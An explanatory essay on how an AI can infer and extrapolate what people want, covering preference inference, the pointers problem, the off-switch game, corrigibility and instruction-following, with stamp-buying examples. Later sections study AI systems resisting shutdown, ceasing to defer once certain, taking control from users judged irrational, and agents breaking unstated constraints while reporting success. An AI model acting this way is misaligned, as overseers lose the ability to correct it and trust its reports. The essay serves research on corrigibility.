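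The AI must also decide which changes in Anna count as improvements. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky notes that if he were addicted to heroin he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He wants the AI to judge possible futures by his current values. By that standard, a later Anna's indifference to stamps is a reason to stop buying them only if the present Anna would respect how it came about.

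Even a correct extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't determine what the AI should do. Yudkowsky lists several ways he could respond to the same volition, only some of which leave the choice to Fred. He could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower or secretly move the diamond. He could also let Fred make his own mistake, so that Fred chooses more carefully next time.

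For the "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" level, Arbital recommends warning the user unless people strongly trust the AI's model. A warning about the forgery takes a minute of Anna's time and lets her correct the AI if it is wrong. Acting without asking can still be reasonable when the extrapolation is short and she can easily refuse the result. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring that.

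Anthropic's guidance for Claude takes a similar approach. Claude may voice concerns about a request but should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It should consider their wellbeing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what they "really" want. The guidance uses extrapolation in one place, where it treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

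Warnings can also go wrong, because an AI that chooses which arguments Anna hears can influence what she decides. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which the AI reports that a wiser user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes and might change their mind about some things.

### Whose volition to start from

Suppose the stamp request arrives from Anna's computer while both Anna and Ben are in the room, and the AI can't tell which of them typed it. It might try to settle who "me" is by extrapolation:

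1. The AI asks what the speaker would say "me" referred to if the speaker knew more and thought longer.
2. To answer, it has to run its procedure on a model of the speaker.
3. It therefore has to choose between its model of Anna and its model of Ben, which is the choice it was trying to make.
4. If it runs the procedure on both, it gets an answer for each, and the answers may differ.
5. It could use another extrapolation to choose between the answers, but that one would also need a person to start from.

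Extrapolation is a function, E, that takes a person and returns that person's wishes. The AI can calculate E(Anna) or E(Ben), but it can't calculate E(me) until it has identified "me" by some other means. Arbital describes the result as fixed for a given person at a given moment, so the AI also needs to know which moment to use. If a machine has divided Anna in two since she typed the request, the AI has to choose whether to start from one of the two women, and which one, or from Anna as she was before.

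Yudkowsky similarly argues that you can ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. Asking which definition of "flongy", an invented word, you would choose if you were flongier doesn't work, because you would need the definition first. He compares a person's volition to a mountain, and their current self to the foothills from which the extrapolation has to climb.

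Once the AI knows whose volition to extrapolate, a short extrapolation can correct other mistakes about people, such as Anna typing "me" when she meant her mother.

The circle does no harm when every candidate's extrapolated wishes favour the same action.

| Situation | Starting from Anna | Starting from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is planning a birthday surprise for Anna | send the stamps to Anna | send the stamps to Anna |
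| The only stamps on offer are forgeries | don't buy them | don't buy them |
| Each wants the stamps for themselves | send the stamps to Anna | send the stamps to Ben |

In the first two situations, the AI can act without knowing who typed the request. In the third, it can still do whatever both Anna and Ben would approve of, such as finding a good set and asking the dealer to hold it until the AI knows the address. But it has to be right about who the candidates are. If Anna's daughter Lena typed the request, the AI can't tell where the stamps should go from what Anna and Ben agree on.

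Averaging the candidates' wishes doesn't break the circle either. Suppose the stamps are worth 10 to Anna and 8 to Ben, and neither gains anything if the other gets them. If the AI gives Anna's wishes a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w, it sends the stamps to Anna when

10w > 8(1 − w)

which means when w is more than 4/9. With equal weights the stamps go to Anna, and with a weight of 0.4 for Anna they go to Ben. Neither E(Anna) nor E(Ben) contains the right value of w, and Anna and Ben might each recommend a different one.

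CEV has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because someone has to decide whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital proposes everyone now alive. This is a simple boundary that people could agree on, and they could later include animals or the dead if they would want to on reflection. A commenter on the page lists alternatives, such as equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, weight according to current influence, or weight for future generations. Extrapolation can't choose between these, because it needs a rule of this kind before it can start.

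Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind as long as each leads to a good world. That may be a sensible attitude to the future of humanity, where many outcomes could be very good, but it doesn't help an AI decide which of two addresses to send a parcel to.

The starting person therefore has to come from outside the extrapolation, for instance from an email header, a login or a rule. Under a rule in Anthropic's document, Claude should identify its principals by their role in the conversation and treat instructions inside a shared email as information, not commands. When Ben forwards Anna's email to his AI, the AI starts from Ben. He wants the AI to deal with Anna's request, so a short extrapolation from him leads to Anna's address. The rule is less useful when someone types at Anna's computer,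 because the user is whoever is typing and the AI may be unable to tell who that is.

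## Limits on what can be inferred about a person's wishes

An AI that knows "me" means Anna still has to work out what she wants. It can use her requests, her past orders and whatever else it sees her do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers wishes from such evidence, and extrapolation has to start from those wishes. Even all of this evidence may not be enough to determine what she wants.

### Three explanations of one habit

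Suppose Otto buys a sheet of stamps every Saturday. The obvious explanation is that he loves stamps, but he may be compulsive and buy them whether he wants them or not. A far-fetched explanation is that he hates stamps, and that he flawlessly works out which option he will like least and takes it.

Each explanation combines a wish with a way of turning wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the wish a reward function, R, and the way of acting on it a planner, p. The planner includes all of a person's biases and blunders. If π stands for everything Otto would do in every situation, an explanation fits his conduct when

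p(R) = π

| Planner | Reward | What would help Otto |
|---|---|---|
| picks what he values most | a stamp is worth +1 | buying him stamps |
| buys stamps whatever he values | a stamp is worth 0 | helping him stop |
| picks what he values least | a stamp is worth −1 | keeping stamps away from him |

All three predict a purchase every Saturday. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is, as the compulsive Otto's does.

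Watching Otto for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answer is also behaviour. If Otto always picked what he values least, he would say he loves stamps, because that answer would get him more of them.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. These wishes are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect the steps of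 her reasoning might be able to tell which wish she had, but only if they knew what each step referred to.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Any set of observations fits many theories, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't eliminate the backwards Otto, if we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. This makes the program hardly any longer, and Otto's conduct stays the same because the signs cancel out.

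Some useless explanations are probably even shorter than the sensible one. In one, Otto wants nothing, and his planner is just a list of what he does. In another, his only wish at each moment is to do exactly what he is doing. Both need little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation has to produce the same behaviour and also specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which can take a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

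Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 1,000 bits to describe Otto's conduct, 1,020 to give a useless explanation of it and 1,200 to give the sensible one. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. The useless explanation then starts out 2^180 (more than 10^54) times as probable as the sensible one. Both predict Otto's conduct perfectly, so no observation of him will change that ratio.

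Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew the right explanation.

### Where an AI gets its assumptions about people

Nobody who knew Otto would seriously suspect him of hating stamps. People often agree about what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wishes are likely. If we assume that people mostly pursue what they want and are pleased when they get it, the backwards Otto becomes very unlikely, and further evidence can help us choose between the other two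 explanations. Otto is probably a collector if he spends his Sundays arranging the new stamps in albums, but he probably has a compulsion if he hides the sheets unopened in a drawer and swears each one is the last.

An AI trained on human writing can pick up these assumptions from the text. Novels, advice columns and court reports describe what people did and what others think they wanted. A model that learns to predict such writing learns to attribute wishes much as the writers do. The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour too, and it shows only what people would say Otto wants. Someone still has to decide that the AI should treat this as what he wants, and that decision is a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

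Language models had learned much of this by 2024, when Liu, Geng and colleagues tested several of them for *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025). The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others must like it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

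The models had also learned the common human mistake of thinking other people are more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues had them predict how people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. An AI with this habit would be too quick to conclude that Otto buys stamps because he likes them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) similarly argues that language models infer people's preferences from descriptions of their behaviour even when that behaviour doesn't show what they prefer.

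One remedy is to give less weight to choices that look biased. The usual formula for the probability of a choice can include a factor β, as in exp(β × score), which measures how reliably someone chooses what they value. Most methods use the same β for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to be biased, and varies β accordingly. This improved learning even when the model's estimates of bias were imperfect. In the earlier example of Anna's album, where β was 1, one purchase raised the probability of a wish from 50% to 88%. If signs of compulsion lower β to 0.1, a similar purchase by Otto raises the probability that he loves stamps from 50% to only 55%.

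Some biases can't be detected from a person's choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who learns from the results of past choices but sometimes misperceives those results. Suppose 60% of a dealer's stamps are genuine, and Anna recognises all of these but also takes half of the forgeries for genuine. She will think that 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%, are genuine. If she makes the same mistake with every dealer, she will choose between them exactly as a collector who spots every forgery would if the dealers sold fewer forgeries, so an AI that sees only her choices can't tell the two cases apart.

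An AI can sometimes detect a person's bias by intervening. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of deliberate failures can expose confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict what one expects. A biased buyer who already trusts the dealer keeps buying after an unbiased one would have given up. The test can fail for simpler biases that don't depend on what the buyer expects. It would also require the AI to arrange for Anna to receive forgeries, which conflicts with the aim of helping her.

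A person may also not have an exact wish. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of having them ready-made. If the price Anna would pay for a stamp depends on a number she has just seen, the most accurate estimate may be a range, such as £50 to £70, and better evidence about her wouldn't narrow it.

### Wishes about things in Anna's own picture of the world

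Even if we could settle all this and write down exactly what Anna wants, the description would be in terms of things she believes exist, such as stamps, dealers and forgeries. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why an AI with a different model of the world may find that description hard to use.

People don't directly perceive most of what they care about. Their eyes receive light, and from this they infer the presence of trees, cars and other people. Statisticians call such inferred things latent variables. Yet people care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. Anna wants genuine stamps, and forgeries wouldn't satisfy that wish even if they fooled her for life.

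An AI that overlooks this difference can badly misjudge what a person wants. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice massacres that nobody photographed. The AI may conclude that massacres are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news.

People also care about things their choices never affect. Anna may hope that a collector she will never meet has a happy life, but nothing she buys will show it. De Font-Reaulx concludes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI must predict most of what people value from a limited sample.

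The main difficulty Wentworth raises is that the AI can interpret Anna's wishes using either her picture of the world or its own, and both cause problems. If it uses hers, it will make her mistakes. If it uses its own, which is better, her wishes may refer to things that picture doesn't contain. An extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, when there are no ghosts.

A milder case could easily come up at a stamp auction. Anna wants a genuine copy of a rare stamp and divides stamps into genuine ones and forgeries. The AI knows that the post office made official reprints from the original plates forty years later. Although these reprints aren't forgeries, they aren't quite what she had in mind.

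*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to carry wishes over from an old model of the world to a new one. It assigns each state w of the new model a set of probabilities over the states z of the old one, then averages the old values:

value of w = Σ P(z | w) × U(z), added up over all states z

Suppose a genuine stamp is worth £200 to Anna and a forgery nothing. If a reprint counts as genuine with probability 0.7, it is worth £140 to her. The proposal sets these probabilities so that the two models make similar predictions about what an observer will see. But how much Anna would value a reprint depends on why she wants the stamp. A reprint may be as good as an original if she likes the design, but it is worth little if she wants something that people used in 1850. The AI can't learn which is true by comparing the two models.

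What the AI should do depends on how badly the concept fits:

- If every plausible translation favours the same action, the AI can go ahead. It can buy an original that costs no more than the reprint, because an original is genuine in every sense.
- If the translations favour different actions, the AI should explain the distinction to Anna before it spends her money.
- If the concept refers to nothing, the AI should say so and look at what else she wants. Suppose she asks for stamps that will please her father's ghost. The AI shouldn't pretend to have pleased it, but she may still want the stamps in his memory.

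The AI's better picture can also be useful to Anna. Collectors trust experts to decide whether a stamp is genuine, even when they couldn't do the tests themselves, because they accept that the experts are better at judging this. An AI could earn the same trust, provided it aims at what Anna means by "genuine" and not at whatever would convince her.

### When a concept is sure to have a counterpart

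The best reply to the pointers problem is that many concepts correspond to real patterns that any capable observer would find. Wentworth himself says that even an alien could recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this kind of match is certain.

If a sheet of stamps is cut in half, anyone who examines either half can tell which printing plate made it. Once they know the plate, they can't learn anything about one half from the remaining details of the other, such as stray smudges. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if each part alone is enough to identify it and it accounts for everything the parts have in common. Their own examples include the temperature of a gas, which can be measured in any small region.

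Suppose an AI makes the same predictions about the two halves but explains them with its own concepts. If those concepts account for everything the halves share, they must contain enough information to identify the plate, because the halves share it. So the AI's concepts can be translated into ours. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, for AIs of this kind, only natural latents are guaranteed to be translatable in this way. Both results hold approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

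They also give everyday evidence that concepts usually match. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide the world in much the same way as adults. Different neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. Anna can therefore be confident that a capable AI has a concept of a stamp. She can be less confident about "finest" or "a good haul", which depend partly on her taste. The theorem also doesn't establish which word goes with which concept, so the AI still has to work that out.

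### The council that decides what ants want

Even perfect translation only covers concepts that people already have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI as far ahead of people as people are of ants. It would have options that nobody could think of, and human concepts would fit those options badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He assumes that the humans really do obey, and describes the results in seven short fictional memoirs.

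In one memoir, ants have made humans find it very satisfying to kill anteaters. The humans cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals next to ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden it in advance or understand it afterwards.

Another memoir describes a safer rule, which lets humans study whatever they like but take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans identify it and steer infected ants away from the others. They may not develop an antifungal drug, because ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse.

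The last memoir comes closest to extrapolated volition. Its narrator is a spaceship engineer who works on accelerating some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, despite disagreement among its members, that ants would probably want this if they understood it. The members gave up trying to discuss such things with the ants long ago, and now interpret the little that ants can communicate. The engineer hasn't had time to study all of the many competing theories of how to do this.

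Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would have to be different from any actual ant. When an AI extrapolates what Anna would want if she knew a stamp was a forgery, it adds one fact to a mind that can understand it. To extrapolate an ant's view of relativity, the council would have to invent most of the mind. It could do this in many ways, with different results, and nothing about the ant would make one of them correct. Conitzer points out that if the council decided to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, not on anything the ants wanted.

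Unlike ants, people can state general wishes about things they don't understand, such as "don't do anything to us that you can't explain". They can also accept a treatment without understanding how it works, as patients often do, because they understand what it is for. A rule that limited an AI to results people can understand would therefore allow the antifungal drug. It might also allow the anteater farms, since ants can understand the result, a dead anteater, without understanding that the farms are a side effect.

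Conitzer doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He suggests that people might settle for some of the limited arrangements in the memoirs, if they admit how much they are giving up. They might also feel safer leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI if there are objective facts about right and wrong for it to discover.

He also thinks that many researchers have a less extreme kind of AI in mind, for which their methods may be more suitable. He lists five possibilities:

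- AI that is only somewhat ahead of people, so that with effort and help they could still understand its decisions well enough to contribute. Conitzer isn't sure why anyone would be confident of this, and notes that quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what people can grasp.
- AI that is vastly better at some things, such as speed or engineering, but worse than people at others. He finds this more realistic, and such an AI could still cause a disaster.
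- AI that imitates people well enough to be effective and dangerous, though its understanding is shallow.
- AI that isn't superintelligent but could build an AI that is. People might want to prevent this, or want help in deciding whether to do it, but this AI would probably be as unable as they are to see things as a superintelligence would.
- AI that is far more intelligent than people but doesn't know what it is like to be human. People might be able to supply what it lacks.

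### Small orders and very large powers

The gap between behaviour and wishes can affect even a £60 stamp order. If Otto's AI sets up an automatic delivery based on his weekly purchases, it may be feeding a habit he is trying to break. Ordinary assumptions about people will usually prevent this mistake, and if they don't, he can cancel the delivery. Mismatched concepts, as with the reprints, are rarer in everyday shopping, because Anna and her AI mean the same thing by "stamp", "£60" and "my address". Conitzer's problem doesn't arise, because Anna can understand everything a dealer sells.

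An AI with power over a whole society would face all three problems at once. It would have to decide matters on which people's past choices provide no evidence, and it could create things that their concepts don't clearly cover, such as software copies of people. It might also find options that nobody could evaluate. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that an AI trying to satisfy people's wishes can do better by its own standards by taking control away from them if it considers their behaviour irrational. Otto's AI could do this on a small scale by blocking his bank card, but he could ring the bank to unblock it.

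## Asking, narrow tasks and instruction-following as ways to need less modelling

Anna knows what she wants better than her AI does, so asking her can replace a lot of guesswork. The AI can also work with a rougher model of her if it buys a little at a time, takes on only tasks that end, or only carries out her instructions. These approaches leave some of the work to Anna, who has to answer questions, set tasks and check results.

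### When a question is worth asking

When the AI weighed the readings of Anna's request, it gave her usual £60 a probability of 84% and her whole bank balance 16%. Suppose it costs her 50 if the AI buys too little, because she misses a sale, and 5,000 if it empties her account by mistake. Answering a question costs her 2. (These are invented figures in arbitrary units, and they ignore the very unlikely reading that allows fraud.)

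| What the AI does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Spends the usual £60 | 0.16 × 50 = 8 |
| Spends the whole balance | 0.84 × 5,000 = 4,200 |
| Asks, then does what she says | 2 |

The AI should ask. If Anna is in a meeting and a question would cost her 10, it should spend the £60 without asking.

The same calculation works for any probability p that Anna meant the whole balance. Spending £60 has an expected loss of 50 × p, and spending the balance has an expected loss of 5,000 × (1 − p). Asking has a loss of 2, so it is better than both when p is between 4% and 99.96%. If the AI can't reach Anna, it should still spend only £60 unless it is more than 99% sure that she meant the whole balance.

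Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question in this way:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Here the best action without asking has an expected cost of 8, and a truthful answer would reduce that to zero. The question is therefore worth 8, and the AI should ask it if asking costs less than that. The formula also helps choose between questions. In the paper's example, someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the second question matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Asking Anna whether her stamps should come in one envelope or two is worth almost nothing, even though she surely has a view.

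An AI has less need to ask when its mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the sale lasts all week, so Anna can order more tomorrow if £60 was too little, and the loss from the mistake is 5 instead of 50. Spending £60 now has an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking a question. The AI now needs to be only 60% sure of the modest reading to skip the question, down from 96%. Returns have the same effect on large orders. If dealers took everything back for a fee of 100, an AI that couldn't ask would need to be only two-thirds sure, instead of 99% sure, before it preferred the large order. An AI that takes small, reversible steps can therefore work with a less accurate model of Anna.

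### Commands and stated goals as evidence

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

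Suppose the robot is Anna's AI and the action is a bid on some stamps. The AI thinks there is a 70% chance that buying them would leave her 20 better off and a 30% chance that it would leave her 30 worse off.

- If it bids at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the bid and Anna always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 20 = 14, because she stops every bad bid.

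The paper proves that proposing is never worse than the other two moves if the human always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information about what she values. The robot would have no such reason to risk being switched off by a lightning strike, because whether lightning strikes is unrelated to whether the plan is bad.

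People also press the switch by mistake, or fail to press it. To cover this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better for her, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very unsure and she judges well. It has less reason if it strongly expects the action to be good and she is likely to overrule it anyway. Sometimes it shouldn't wait at all. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

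Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less sure of everything, but that would also make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

A goal that someone writes down can also be evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who gives a robot a reward function for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The maps she has in mind contain no lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may later drive through some. The paper proposes a robot that infers what Alice could have wanted when she wrote the function. It assumes that she was more likely to choose a function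 that would produce good results on the maps she had in mind. On a map without lava, a robot that avoids lava and one that ignores it behave in the same way, so her function is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The paper compares this to Grice's account of conversation, with the designer as the speaker.

Fraud is like the lava in Anna's case. If she asks for a high count of stamps while thinking of ordinary dealers, her request isn't evidence of what she would accept from an AI that can defraud them. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that she doesn't mind fraud and that she would deduct 12 million points for it. A fraud that brings in ten million stamps scores ten million in the first case and minus two million in the second. An AI that went by the average, four million, would commit the fraud. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot judge each plan by its worst case instead.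 Fraud then scores minus two million and an honest order of 300 stamps scores 300, so the AI places the order.

In simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered the lava less often than a literal one. These were simple grid worlds, and the method can work only if the robot's list of possible wishes includes something close to the right one. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Anna's AI might likewise ignore an honest bargain from an unfamiliar kind of seller. According to the paper, follow-up questions to the designer will probably be the key to fixing this. The method would then show the AI where Anna's words give no guidance, and she would supply it.

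### An AI that thinks it has learned enough

An AI that defers to Anna because it is unsure what she wants may stop deferring when it becomes sure. Suppose that after a year of orders it is 99.9% certain that a bid is worth 20 to her, with a 0.1% chance that the bid would lose her 30, and that she mistakenly rejects one good bid in a hundred. Bidding at once is worth 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 30, or 19.95. Proposing the bid is worth 0.999 × 0.99 × 20, or 19.78, so the AI bids without asking her. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot completely certain of what the human wants has no reason to wait for her unless she never makes a mistake.

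Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts their dispute with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask people about colours, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

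An AI that stops asking does little harm if it has learned Anna's wishes correctly, but it is dangerous if it is certain and wrong. Suppose Otto really loves stamps, but his AI's starting assumptions led it to conclude that he has a compulsion. When he tells it to stop blocking his orders, it may treat this as another symptom. More observation won't necessarily correct the AI, because the same behaviour can fit opposite wishes.

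*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore argues that an off switch should work even if the designers made critical errors in the AI's starting assumptions or reward function, since that is when people need it most. The paper suggests a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system, in an AI that has no incentive to remove it.

An AI's private knowledge can also weaken its deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown even if she is perfectly rational. For example, Anna's AI may have read that a stamp is about to rise in price and expect her to reject the bid because she hasn't read this. The AI could tell her what it read. More communication never lowers their expected result, but when they can exchange only a limited amount,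 it sometimes makes the robot defer less.

Another remedy is to make deference a goal of its own. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact, and finally doing the task, for which the reward is limited. On paper, deference then no longer depends on uncertainty, and no number of stamps can outweigh a refusal from Anna, even if the AI is sure she is mistaken. But the usual training of language models doesn't guarantee that an AI's goals will have this order.

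### Tasks that come to an end

"As many as possible" has no natural end, but the AI could turn it into a task that does, such as "get 300 stamps for at most £60 by Friday". Arbital calls an AI that works only on such tasks task-directed. Once it has finished, further effort shouldn't raise its score. It can ask questions before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the job. Its designers also have less to describe, because explaining "cure cancer" to a machine without leaving room for side effects is probably easier than explaining everything that people value. It is still hard, and Arbital describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

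An AI with a limited goal can still put unlimited effort into it. If the AI scores 1 for having 300 stamps by Friday and 0 otherwise, it can raise its chance of success from 99% to nearly 100% by ordering from ten dealers at once. The £60 limit prevents that, but the AI could find other ways to make success a little more certain. Designers therefore also want an AI that doesn't try too hard. If they ask it to paint one car pink, it should paint one car and stop. Another risk is that a powerful AI that does whatever task it is given may tempt the people giving the orders to misuse it.

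Arbital describes a kind of task-directed AI that knows a great deal about the physical world but may model human minds only in very limited ways, if at all. It might be excellent at printing stamps but would be poor at choosing them for Anna.

In the comments on the page, two people disagree about how much narrow tasks reduce the need for modelling. One argues that an AI can't follow an instruction like "do no harm" unless it can predict what the user would call harm. If it can do that, the commenter says, it might as well predict the instructions too, since consulting a person about every decision soon becomes impractical. The commenter thinks most wrong predictions would be harmless, because even a crude model of a user is enough to predict that he won't order his own death.

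The other commenter replies that an AI could make a burrito without knowing what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It could follow the simpler rule of avoiding unnecessary effects and reporting any large ones in advance. They also worry that a powerful search for plans the user would approve will find one that he approves by mistake and that kills him.

The second commenter has the better case for a £60 order, since an AI needs to know very little about Anna to keep to a spending limit and report anything unusual. But the first is right that the AI still needs some modelling. It has to know roughly what people consider a large effect, or it will either report every envelope or fail to report closing Anna's savings account.

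### Following instructions instead of sharing values

Some people would apply this modest approach even to very capable systems. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) proposes that the central goal of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs) should be to do what their users mean and to check with them. By AGI he means a self-aware AI that pursues goals and directs its own learning. The AI would learn what people usually mean by their words, not what they value deep down. Herd's proposal is narrower than Christiano's intent alignment, which also covers an AI that works out what Anna wants and acts on it without instructions.

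Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee won't raise them by taking customers from another product, because the boss might not want that. Even an employee who is certain that the boss badly wants a holiday won't arrange a month's cover without asking. An AI like this would stop well short of extrapolated volition in the do-what-I-mean hierarchy, and would ask Anna whenever going further seemed useful.

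Herd mainly argues that people can build on partial success. If an AI follows most instructions and roughly understands "tell me the truth", its users can ask how it would interpret various commands, look for mistakes and correct it while it is still weak enough to correct. His plan depends on slow progress, with months or years between human-level and superhuman AI. He estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. That could still leave nearly one request in ten misunderstood, so users would have many mistakes to catch.

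To follow a single order, an AI needs to know only those of Anna's values that affect the order, and it can ask her about some of them. The plan therefore reduces the modelling needed, even if a sceptic is right that an AI can't know what Anna means without knowing what she values. To follow every possible instruction perfectly, an AI might need to know all her values.

Instruction-following has dangers too, several of which Herd lists. An AI that took the goal to an extreme might kill its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it, or seize power to be ready for any later instruction. The aim of following future instructions also conflicts with shutting down on command. And whoever gives the instructions gains a great deal of power. Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that people solve the technical problem but handle the resulting power badly. He claims only that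 building such an AI is a better idea than trying to give an AI human values, not that it is wise. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considered the approach less easy than he had before but more likely, and said it was already the main aim in practice.

### Whether agents ask

These proposals need an AI that notices when it should check, and three studies from October 2026 suggest that many agents don't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AM-Bench* from 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, then blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four kinds of supporting software, for 20,160 runs in total.

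| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is partly a result of the scoring, because an agent can't be expected to obey a rule it hasn't been told. It could have asked, but agents rarely did when constraints were unclear. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would do as well as it did with complete instructions. On that assumption, success would rise by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

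This makes sense, since an agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck, while one that doesn't know a rule breaks the rule and still finishes the job. Anna's AI will probably notice if it doesn't know what to buy, but if it doesn't know that she refuses to deal with a certain seller, it may order from him and report success. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the supporting software. With one program, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, and with the other three in about 9% to 11%.

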